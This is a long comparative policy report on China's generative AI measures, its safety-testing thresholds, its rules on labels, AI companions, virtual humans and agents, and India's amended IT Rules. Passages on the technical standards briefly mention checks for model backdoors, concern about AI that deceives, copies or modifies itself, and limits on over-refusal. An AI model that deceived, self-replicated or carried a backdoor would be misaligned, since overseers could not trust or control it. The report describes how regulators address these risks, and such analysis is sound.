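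The final text replaced both guarantees with a duty to make an effort. A single false answer could have counted as a breach under the draft, but under the final text a regulator would have to argue that the provider had failed to take effective measures. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (Pi, 2024) describes the data provisions as having changed from obligations to guidelines. This slightly overstates the change, because Article 7 still binds providers and Article 19 lets regulators require them to explain the source, amount and labelling of their data.

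The drafters relaxed the rules on factual mistakes but did not relax the political limits in the same way. Article 4 still forbids generating content that incites subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, even if the provider took reasonable measures to prevent it. Article 9 still makes providers legally responsible as producers of the content, although it no longer states, as the draft did, that this covers everything their product generates.

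The draft gave providers three months to retrain their models to prevent a repeat of any output that broke the measures, including an inaccurate one. Developers cannot guarantee this, because retraining makes an answer less likely but not impossible. The final text dropped the deadline and applies only to illegal content, but it added a requirement that providers report that content to the authorities.

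The draft included a fine in the same range as one the CAC had proposed for deep synthesis and then dropped, and the final measures dropped this fine too. Regulators can still fine a provider whose conduct breaches the statutes on cybersecurity, data security or personal information, but a company that breaches only the measures faces suspension at most.

Some deletions from the draft matter less than they appear to. The final text dropped the requirement to collect users' real identities, but the deep synthesis rule still requires identity checks before users can publish what they make. The final text also dropped a ban on profiling users from what they type, though providers still may not collect personal information they do not need.

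The new articles mostly promote the industry. They support shared computing power and public platforms for training data, and they require officials who inspect a company to keep its trade secrets confidential. The new Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which gives a clearer basis for measures like those taken against ChatGPT.

### The research exemption

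Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A hospital that uses a model to summarise its own records and a laboratory that trains a model but keeps it in-house therefore have no duties under the measures. The exemption applies regardless of size or capability, covering the most powerful unreleased models as well as student projects.

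How much the rule's scope narrowed depends on how one reads the draft. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop co-organised by Google, treats the draft as covering every use of generative AI, including research, and describes the narrower scope as the most significant change. DigiChina's translation supports that reading. But the Chinese sentence is ambiguous and could also mean only people who develop or use these products to serve the public. If so, the exemption confirmed a limit that was already in the draft.

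The law firm Han Kun wrote in July 2023 that the exemption greatly reduced companies' compliance burden while they were developing a model. The exemption also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

The exemption gives less relief to a company that plans to release its model. Once the service opens to the public, Article 7 applies to the data used in training, including data the company gathered while exempt, so the company needs to keep proper records from the beginning.

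### Who pressed for the changes

While the draft was open for comment, Chinese scholars, companies and policymakers debated in public how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry. Sun and Zeng note that industry participants and legal experts made their views known, so outsiders could guess what was in their formal comments. The law firm Han Kun published suggestions on the draft and later reported that the CAC had taken in a wide range of public feedback and revised the text heavily.

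None of this shows who secured which change, and no testimony has emerged comparable to the advisers' testimony about the delivery-worker provision. Law firms also have clients in the industry and some reason to present the outcome as a success for consultation.

The six bodies that joined after the draft may have had as much influence as the commenters. Two of them, the planning commission and the science ministry, had not signed either of the earlier AI rules, and both exist largely to promote development. Unlike the draft, the final text cites the law on scientific and technological progress. These bodies may have asked for the articles on innovation, but this is an inference from their mandates.

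Christodorescu and colleagues think the party deliberately compromised, accepting somewhat looser control of content because it considered leadership in AI so important. This interpretation fits the narrower scope and the dropped guarantees of truth, but it fits the political bans less well because they survived almost intact.

### Turning the rule into numbers

The measures require "effective measures" but set no numerical limit on bad answers that a company could test against. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardisation Administration, supplied the numbers in a technical document, TC260-003. The document is dated 29 February 2024, six and a half months after the measures took effect. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* gives the date as 4 March, when the committee officially presented it.

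The authorities then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, more than two years after the rule it supports. It is only a recommended standard, but providers have a strong reason to follow these documents because TC260-003 calls for them to run its tests before filing a service with the regulator and to submit the results.

Both documents are based on a list of 31 risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, nine discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. The thresholds below come from CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of TC260-003 by a research centre at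 Georgetown University, and are the same in the 2025 standard.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
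| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider also keeps a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which it should update weekly. The category of "illegal and unhealthy" content comes from the CAC's hurried December 2019 rule on the online content ecosystem, which named 11 illegal types and nine unhealthy ones. The 2024 document used those types to restrict the data on which a language model may be trained.

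The last row of the table limits excessive censorship. A cautious provider could pass every other test on outputs with a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive. The bank of questions the model should answer therefore has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so the provider has to train the model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

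The draft's most ambitious demand, that output be truthful, ended up as the only one without a numerical pass mark. Both documents require providers to use technical means to reduce errors and bring answers into line with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but they set no maximum error rate. An answer that incited separatism would count as a failure, but a wrong date in a history answer normally would not.

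Providers write their own question banks and may also mark the answers. Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek also helped draft the 2024 document that set out the tests, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard. Their involvement probably made the thresholds more practical, but it also gave them a reason to set thresholds that their own models could meet.

### A test with invented figures

Suppose a company wants to file its chatbot under the 2024 document. Before training, it samples 1,000 pages from a web forum and finds illegal or unhealthy content on 62 of them, or 6.2 per cent, so it may not collect data from the forum. A news archive has 31 bad pages in 1,000, or 3.1 per cent, so the company may use it. After filtering all its data, the company checks 4,000 items by hand and finds 120 unacceptable ones. The data pass because 97 per cent of the sample is acceptable and the minimum is 96 per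 cent.

The company then tests the finished model. It draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank and judges the answers in three ways, each of which must reach 90 per cent:

- Human reviewers reject 69 answers, for a score of 93.1 per cent.
- A keyword search rejects 58, for a score of 94.2 per cent.
- A classifier, software trained to recognise the 31 risks, rejects 82, for a score of 91.8 per cent.

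The model passes all three. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 97 per cent. But it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 that it should answer, or 8 per cent, and the limit is 15.

Engineers retrain the model to refuse less often and repeat the tests. Reviewers now reject 88 answers, the keyword search 71 and the classifier 96, so the scores fall to 91.2, 92.9 and 90.4 per cent. The model refuses 286 (95.3 per cent) of the questions it should refuse and 13 (4.3 per cent) of those it should answer. It passes, even though it now gives more unacceptable answers than the version that failed. The company chose the questions to provoke bad answers, so the unacceptable rate in ordinary use should be lower than the almost one in ten found here.

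Chance also affects the result. If a model's true rate of acceptable answers were 89 per cent, its average score on 1,000 questions would be 890, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11). Assuming a large question bank, it would reach 900 roughly one time in six. The 2024 document sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a company with a borderline model could keep testing it on new samples until it passed.

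A failed test does not automatically keep a service off the market. Under the 2024 document, a provider that misses some requirements reports that it has "partially met" them and explains what it has done and how it will meet the rest. It can also argue that a different method achieves the same level of safety. Three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative. The regulator then decides what to do.

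### Two routes to market

Article 17 requires a security assessment and the algorithm filing created by the recommendation rule, but it does not require a company to file its model. The final text also dropped the draft's wording that companies had to complete the assessment and filing before offering the service. On paper, the CAC loosened its control over market entry.

In practice, the government kept control over public release. Baidu fully opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public only after a filing and the government's approval, as Pi recounts. Filing became the main route for companies that offer their own models to the public. The provider prepares its assessment report under TC260-003 and applies through the CAC's provincial office, and the application then goes to the national CAC. This filing is in addition to the entry in the algorithm registry.

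The other route, registration, is for applications built on a model that someone else has already filed. For example, a recipe app might send users' questions to Baidu's model through a programming interface and display the answers. Its operator registers the app with the provincial office and does not have to repeat the tests Baidu ran on the model. If the operator trained its own model and offered it to the public, it would have to file that model.

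The 2024 document linked the two routes by requiring providers that build on another company's foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt) to use one its owner has filed. This shut unfiled foreign models out of public Chinese apps. The introduction to the 2025 standard, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), mentions both filing and registration, but neither document explains how to register. The procedure depends on what regulators do in practice, which is convenient for them but makes it harder for a small company to know in advance what it will need.

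The two routes partly address a criticism that Pi made of the measures. Unlike the deep synthesis rule, the measures call both companies that run a service and companies that supply the technology "providers" and give them the same duties. A company that rents a model through an interface cannot prevent discrimination in the choice of training data, as Article 4 requires, because it never sees the data. Registration reduces that company's paperwork, but Article 4 still applies to it.

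### An unamended text

As far as public sources show, the CAC has not amended the Interim Measures since it published them in July 2023, and all 24 articles remain in force. Most of the change since then has come in the standards.

The 2025 standard moved most of the numerical tests into an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text keeps only the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass mark for answers. The standard also dropped several of the 2024 document's requirements, including those to build only on filed models and to assess the supply of chips. Users who repeatedly type banned content still face suspension, but each provider now decides how many attempts to allow, whereas the 2024 document specified three in a row or five in a day.

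The 2025 standard also omits the 2024 document's clause on more distant dangers. That clause directed providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

Other requirements expanded. Providers must now check regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the appendix calls for test questions in every language and medium that the service supports. A new part covers models that run offline on a user's own device, which the deep synthesis rule did not cover. These models need a built-in keyword filter and must receive security updates whenever the device connects to a network. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models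 quickly.

Penalties can also change without an amendment to the measures, because Article 21 relies first on the penalties in other statutes. The legislature amended one of these, the Cybersecurity Law, in 2025.

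## What did China add in 2025 and 2026 for labels, AI companions, virtual humans and agents?

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. Article 20, which *AI Identity* (2026) lists among the rules that bear on AI agents, commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is directed at the state, so a company cannot breach it. But the amendment also raised the law's top fine to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars), which gives more force to the AI rules that rely on the law for their penalties.

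Most of the new duties for companies came from narrow rules that ministries kept adding. The ministries also published several documents that are not yet binding, and journalists sometimes confuse these with the binding rules.

| Document | Published | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rule and its mandatory standard | March and February 2025 | In force since 1 September 2025 |
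| AI ethics review measures | 2 April 2026 | In force |
| Virtual human rule | 3 April 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 6 May |
| AI companion rule | 10 April 2026 | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Policy document |
| Revised internet information services regulation | 3 July 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 2 August |
| Standard on interaction between agents | 29 July 2026 | Draft |

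### Labels that another company can read

The 2023 deep synthesis rule required providers to mark what their tools made but let each company choose the form of the mark, so a video platform had no reliable way to read hidden marks from other companies' generators. The rule also did not require platforms to look for marks. The earlier recommendation rule had required them to label unmarked synthetic items but gave them no way to find any.

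Four agencies filled these gaps with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 14 March 2025. The measures apply to companies that the three earlier AI rules covered. Providers must add a visible label where the deep synthesis rule already called for one. They must also add a hidden label to the metadata of every generated file, the descriptive information stored inside it.

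A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the specifications for labels. A visible label on an image must say that AI generated or synthesised it, sit at an edge or corner, and use characters whose height is at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". A chatbot can show a permanent notice in its window.

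Singer and Sheehan (2026) note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the rule and its standard took effect on the same day. Providers of generative AI had waited more than six months for their standard. Chinese policy experts praised the pairing as a "pioneering breakthrough", and it gave companies five and a half months to build one specified system instead of guessing at several.

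### One video from generator to viewer

Suppose a user asks a video app for a clip of a flooded metro station. The clip is vertical, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high.

1. The app puts "AI-generated" in Chinese at an edge or corner of the opening picture. The characters must be at least 54 pixels high (5 per cent of 1,080) and stay on screen for at least two seconds.
2. The app writes a field with "AIGC" in its name into the file's metadata. The field holds the value 1, meaning that the content is AI-made, along with the app's name or code and a unique number for the clip.
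3. The user downloads the clip, and the file must keep the visible label. If the user asks for a copy without it, the app may agree, provided that its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. It must then keep a record for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file.
4. The user posts the clip on a video platform and must declare that it is AI-made.
5. The platform reads the metadata, finds the value 1 and puts a prominent notice beside the clip. It also adds its own name and its own number for the clip to the metadata.
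6. The viewer sees the platform's notice, even if the user had obtained a copy without the visible label.

If the platform finds no hidden label but the user has declared the clip AI-made, its notice must warn that the content may be AI-made, which the standard codes as 2. If it finds no hidden label and the user has declared nothing, but it detects a visible label or other signs of AI, it must mark the clip as suspected AI content, coded as 3.

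The system is easy to evade. A user who plays the clip and records the screen gets a new file with no AIGC field. If the copy they recorded had no visible label either, the platform has to rely on its own detection software. A digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself, might survive the recording, but the rule only encourages watermarks and the standard sets no requirements for them. The standard also reserves space for a digital signature that would expose a forged label, but companies don't have to use it.

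Article 10 forbids people to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The 2023 ban did not include the word "maliciously", but it also did not mention suppliers of tools. The scheme therefore suits ordinary users who have no reason to hide anything, but does much less against fraudsters, who were probably the people legislators had in mind when they first worried about deepfakes.

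Detection can also wrongly flag human work as AI-generated. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a film review on a knowledge-sharing site that carried the header "Suspected AI-Generated Content" months before the rule took effect. The site also showed the review to fewer people, which was its own policy, since the rule requires only the notice. Human authors whose work is wrongly labelled this way could lose readers. The measures forbid improper labelling that harms others but contain no appeal procedure.

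The measures set no fines. They work partly through app stores, which must check a generative app's labelling materials before listing it, and through algorithm filings, in which companies must supply the same materials. Regulators did act on labels, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) lists labels among the reasons enforcement intensified that year.

### The companion rule between draft and final text

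The generative AI measures of 2023 required providers to prevent minors from relying too heavily on their services, but didn't say how. On 27 December 2025 the CAC returned to the problem with a draft rule on AI companions, prompted mostly by events abroad. When the draft came out, a deputy director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, cited American lawsuits over the chatbot company Character.AI and Italian penalties against the companion app Replika. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports his explanation and notes that a State Council plan had called for faster development of companion AI. The regulators therefore wanted to make companions safer without reducing their number.

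The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rule on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, just over six and a half months after the draft. The comparison below uses translations by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Its translation of the final text appears in *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
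|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (Article 2) | Only services with *continuous* emotional interaction (Article 2) |
| User threatens suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | The provider gives assistance and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13) |
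| Minors | Emotional companionship only with a guardian's consent (Article 12) | No virtual relatives or partners; other companion services need consent for under-14s (Article 14) |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives (Article 13) | Guidance and prominent warnings (Article 15) |
| Training models on users' chats | Only with separate consent (Article 15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Article 16) |
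| After two hours' continuous use | Reminder to take a break (Article 17) | Reminder about time spent (Article 18) |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warning, public criticism or correction order; in serious cases, suspension (Article 29) | The same, plus fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where someone comes to harm (Article 30) |

While the draft was open for revision, Singer and Sheehan warned that its definition could cover nearly every public chatbot, because most will talk about feelings if a user does. The final text adds the word "continuous" and excludes customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research, as long as they do not involve continuous emotional interaction. A general chatbot that someone confides in every night may therefore still fall under the rule, and the text does not specify how frequent or long the exchanges must be to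 count as continuous.

During the drafting, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who helps write standards for TC260, had proposed counting an exchange as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results change its answers, and it replies in a structured empathetic style. A maths tutor that detects frustration and switches to an easier explanation would meet the first two, yet few people would call it a companion. A regulator would need a separate test for whether the emotional interaction is continuous.

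By February 2026, TC260 had invited contributions to a standard for AI companions. In a Xinhua report published the day the companion rule took effect, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute still listed supporting standards among the next steps. The companion rule, unlike the labelling rule, therefore started without its standard, and each company had to decide for itself whether the rule covered its product.

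The draft's human takeover requirement would have obliged every covered service to keep people on call at all hours. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, still describes escalation to human agents as a duty under the final rule, but Article 13 no longer requires it. The final rule kept the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact, which raises another privacy problem, since a user who is hiding something from family may avoid telling the chatbot too.

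*Minors.* The final rule bans virtual intimate relationships for users under 18, whereas the draft would have let a 16-year-old have a virtual boyfriend with a parent's permission. A 16-year-old can still use other companion services without a guardian's consent, but a 12-year-old cannot. The rule does not specify where friendship ends and a "virtual intimate relationship" begins. The ban also works only if providers can tell who is under 18, and they must take "effective measures" to do so while protecting users' privacy.

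The final text dropped a draft provision that would have let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that a 16-year-old might lose years of private conversations because a parent thought they had become addicted. Guardians can still block particular characters, limit spending and see a general picture of how the child uses the service.

*Older users.* The draft would have banned companies from offering an older widow a chatbot that speaks as her late husband. The final rule permits this, subject to the general bans on emotional manipulation and encouraging dependence. The change has no published explanation. Officials may have weighed the risk of deception against the comfort such a service could give, or they may have found the ban hard to reconcile with their promotion of companionship for the elderly.

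Most Chinese chatbots use conversations for training unless the user opts out, so the draft companion rules, which required separate consent, would have denied developers some of their best data. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would soften this requirement. The final version does, but perhaps less than it appears to, because people tell companions about illness and other matters that Chinese law may treat as sensitive.

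Regulators had cut proposed fines from two earlier rules, but this time they added fines that were not in the draft. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about 28,000 US dollars), which would matter to a start-up but hardly to Tencent. Suspension of the service or of new registrations is the heavier penalty.

Earlier rules also apply to companion services, which must label AI-made content and file their algorithms under the 2022 recommendation rule. They must also send the provincial CAC a security assessment when they launch, and again when they pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Several large providers restricted or withdrew user-made characters before July, although *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cautions that this does not show the companion rule caused any particular decision.

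### Virtual humans: a rule about appearance

A week before the final companion rule, the CAC published a draft on virtual humans, the digital figures that present products, answer customers and perform on Chinese video platforms. Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who advises retailers, summarises the draft's definition as a figure that exists outside the physical world, imitates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact. Either a computer or a real person may control it. The draft would therefore cover an animated shop assistant controlled by an actor in a motion-capture suit, even if no generative model is involved.

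According to MLex's *China issues draft rules to tighten oversight of AI virtual humans* (2026), the draft sets requirements on personal rights, service standards, labels, filing and security assessments. These would apply to technology suppliers, users, the companies that run the services and the platforms that show them.

The companion rule applies to any service that keeps up an emotional relationship, regardless of appearance, including a text-only girlfriend, while the virtual human draft applies to anything that looks human, whatever its purpose, including a livestream host selling shoes. An animated girlfriend would fall under both. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) regard the virtual human draft as the missing layer between conversation and physical robots. The industry ministry published a system of standards for physical robots in the same weeks.

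Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026) reports that the CAC accepted comments on the draft until 6 May. No final text appears to have followed by early December, so the draft imposes no duties. Existing rules still apply to virtual humans. The deep synthesis rule requires consent prompts for copied faces and voices, and the labelling rule covers AI-made figures that might mislead viewers.

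### Agents: plans, standards and a pledge

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser or a payment account, so its mistakes can have effects beyond a bad answer. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued "implementation opinions" on agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which agents in high-risk fields such as health care and public safety would face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk ones would rely on self-regulation. Users would still make the final decisions about what an agent does, and a national platform would give agents digital identities so that officials could trace them.

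The word "regulations" in that headline is wrong. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document guidelines and places it within the State Council's "AI plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. The document is as much about adoption as control. City News Service reports that it sets a target of 70 per cent adoption in major industries by 2027 and lists 19 encouraged uses. It instructs officials to set up filing and recall schemes, so companies have no duty to file under it until a ministry creates the filing system.

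The technical work is further along. In April, TC260 published a 90-page report that divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, explains that the report followed separate official warnings about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that drew great attention early in the year. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But the report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control of agents. It recommends eight new standards and gives six priority over the next one to two years.

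On 29 July, TC260 opened a consultation on a draft standard for agent interactions. Under the draft, an agent would have to prove its identity to other agents and tools and would get only the permissions it needs, so an impostor could not simply ask a company's purchasing agent to send money. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) describes the safeguards as recommendations. On 4 November, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents, with eight broad commitments on matters such as security and user protection. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact to Govern* (2026) calls it self-regulatory, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

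The rules that bind agents were written for other things. If a public app books travel, the generative AI measures govern the text it writes, the labelling rule may require it to label that text, and the privacy statute governs how it handles a passport number. If it also acts as a companion, the companion rule applies. None of the AI-specific rules requires it to ask before spending the user's money, though taking such actions is what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists agents among the risks, but no legal instrument for them has followed.

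Courts have begun to fill part of the gap. The Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative software in an opinion on AI liability, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. If the travel app buys 40 tickets instead of four, its provider is liable for the loss only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomously a system acts, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. The court set a harsher standard for AI in physical form, such as robots. Providers of agents therefore have a reason to build in safeguards now, but they won't know exactly which ones the law expects until judges decide cases.

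### Ethics review before release

Ten ministries and agencies, led by the industry ministry, issued trial measures on AI ethics review in spring 2026. Duan and colleagues report that the measures were published and took effect on 2 April. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) dates them to 20 March, which may be when the ministries signed them.

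The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had called for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that condition, AI Safety in China reports. An institution can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects also need a review by experts, which cannot be carried out by the centre that did the first review.

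Ethics review covers activity that the generative AI measures exempt, since a committee can examine a project while it is still in the laboratory. How much protection this adds depends on the committees, and the institution under review will appoint the members of most of them. State bodies were still planning standards for assessing ethical risk and training reviewers when the ethics measures appeared, so the first committees had to start with general principles.

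### Rewriting the internet regulation of 2000

The most far-reaching proposal of 2026 is a draft revision of China's basic regulation on internet information services, which dates from 2000. MLex's *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94. The CAC published the draft on 3 July. According to its notice, this was a second consultation, held after officials had revised an earlier version to reflect the amended Cybersecurity Law and public comments.

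The draft has a separate section on "intelligent information services", its term for online services that apply AI. Providers would have to manage the content their systems generate and label it as the mandatory standard requires, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). Platforms could not use illegal or "negative" content as a tag for a user's interests, or manipulate trending lists to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision. Companies that commit serious violations could go on a blacklist that limits or bars them from offering internet services.

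Most of this is familiar from the recommendation and labelling rules, but its legal rank would be higher. A State Council regulation would give the ministries a firmer basis for duties they now derive from general statutes, though it would be slower to revise than their own rules.

The draft might also cover agents. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted by CCTV News, says they would need the telecommunications authority's approval before operating. Her reading is plausible for agents that companies offer online, but approval would show only that a provider has basic security systems and would not determine what an agent may do without asking.

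The legislature is also considering a narrower statute, a draft law against online violence that Li reports would ban using deepfakes to abuse people. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration asked for comments on another set of draft policy opinions, this one about data for AI. Xinhua lists twelve measures, including applying data property rights to the training and running of models, encouraging companies to pay for data, and clarifying who is responsible when data changes hands. Under the draft, officials would keep adjusting the data rules as new kinds of AI business appear.

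## How have India and South Korea revised their rules on synthetic media?

India's IT ministry has kept amending one text, the Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules), whereas China's ministries usually add a new rule for each application. South Korea's parliament amended the election law and the criminal law separately before it passed a general AI statute. India mainly regulates the platforms that carry synthetic media, while South Korea's criminal provisions punish the people who make it.

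### An advisory that lasted two weeks

India's rules rest on the Information Technology Act of 2000. Section 79 protects an "intermediary", a company that stores or transmits other people's content, from liability for what its users post if it exercises due diligence. Section 87 lets the government write rules, including those that define due diligence, without a new act of parliament. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection, known as safe harbour, and could then be sued over a defamatory video that a user posted.

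India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) first responded to deepfakes and generative AI with advisories, letters that remind companies of their duties and explain how the ministry reads the rules. One in December 2023 dealt with misinformation spread through deepfakes. In the next, on 1 March 2024, the ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also suggested a pop-up to warn users that a model's answers might be wrong, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

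On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that required no permission. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a note from an Indian law firm, attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text. The ministry still urged companies to label AI-generated content and said they were often negligent about due diligence, according to LatestLY's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models, calls for labelling content* (2024). For two weeks India had, on paper, asked for more than China's generative AI measures, which do not require a company to finish its filing before launch.

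Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the episode as evidence of an agile government. This is generous, because the ministry could retreat easily. As IAPP points out, advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. The ministry also seems not to have thought the permission scheme through, since it dropped it after two weeks.

### From draft to binding rule in four months

The ministry moved to binding rules on 22 October 2025, when it published draft amendments on "synthetically generated information". Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the public at first had until 6 November to comment. Under the draft, large social media platforms would have to ask users whether an upload was synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label synthetic content. The official text, reproduced in *India's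 New IT Rules 2025* (2025), made platforms responsible for ensuring that no synthetic content appeared without a declaration or label.

The draft also required the label to cover at least 10 per cent of the visual display or, in audio, fill the first 10 per cent of the running time. On an image 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, this would have meant a strip 108 pixels deep across the full width. An hour-long synthetic audiobook chapter would have needed six minutes of disclosure at the start.

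The ministry published the final amendment on 10 February 2026, a month after an international outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Drafting took four months, about as long as for China's generative AI measures, but companies had only ten days' notice of the final wording before it took effect on 20 February.

Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the final text drops the 10 per cent rule and requires only a prominent label. The new definition excludes AI-written text. It covers only audio and visual material that appears real and that viewers are likely to mistake for a real person or event. It also excludes good-faith editing, so a photographer who corrects the colours in a portrait need not label it.

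The government's guide, Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, sets out the requirements that remain. Companies whose tools make synthetic media must use technical measures to prevent unlawful output, and must attach labels and identifying metadata to the rest. Large social media platforms must have users declare whether content is synthetic, and must verify the declaration before publication. Unlike China, India issued no technical standard for a common metadata format.

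The final text also set much shorter deadlines for removing content, which the October draft had not proposed. The deadlines apply whether or not AI made the content. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026) gives the old and new limits.

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
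| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

An example with invented figures shows the effect of the change in the first row. Suppose officials send a platform 400 notices in one evening and each takes 15 minutes to assess, which makes 100 hours of work. With three reviewers on duty around the clock, the platform could finish within 36 hours. To finish within three hours, it would need 34 working at once. It could also remove everything and check later, which would be cheaper.

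*India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, predicts that platforms will remove too much content in this way to keep safe harbour. CCIA asked the government to pause the rules and reopen consultation. It has an obvious interest, and it weakens its case by listing labelling as a surprise when the draft had plainly proposed it. Its complaint about the deadlines is fair, since nobody outside government had a chance to comment on them.

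The rules show other signs of hurry. A day after publishing them, the ministry issued an FAQ explaining which uses of AI needed no label, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026). On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that had cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code, which defines the crimes.

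### What India did next

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the February rules took effect, the ministry published another draft. The draft, in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), would require platforms to follow the ministry's written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice as part of their due diligence. Until then, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

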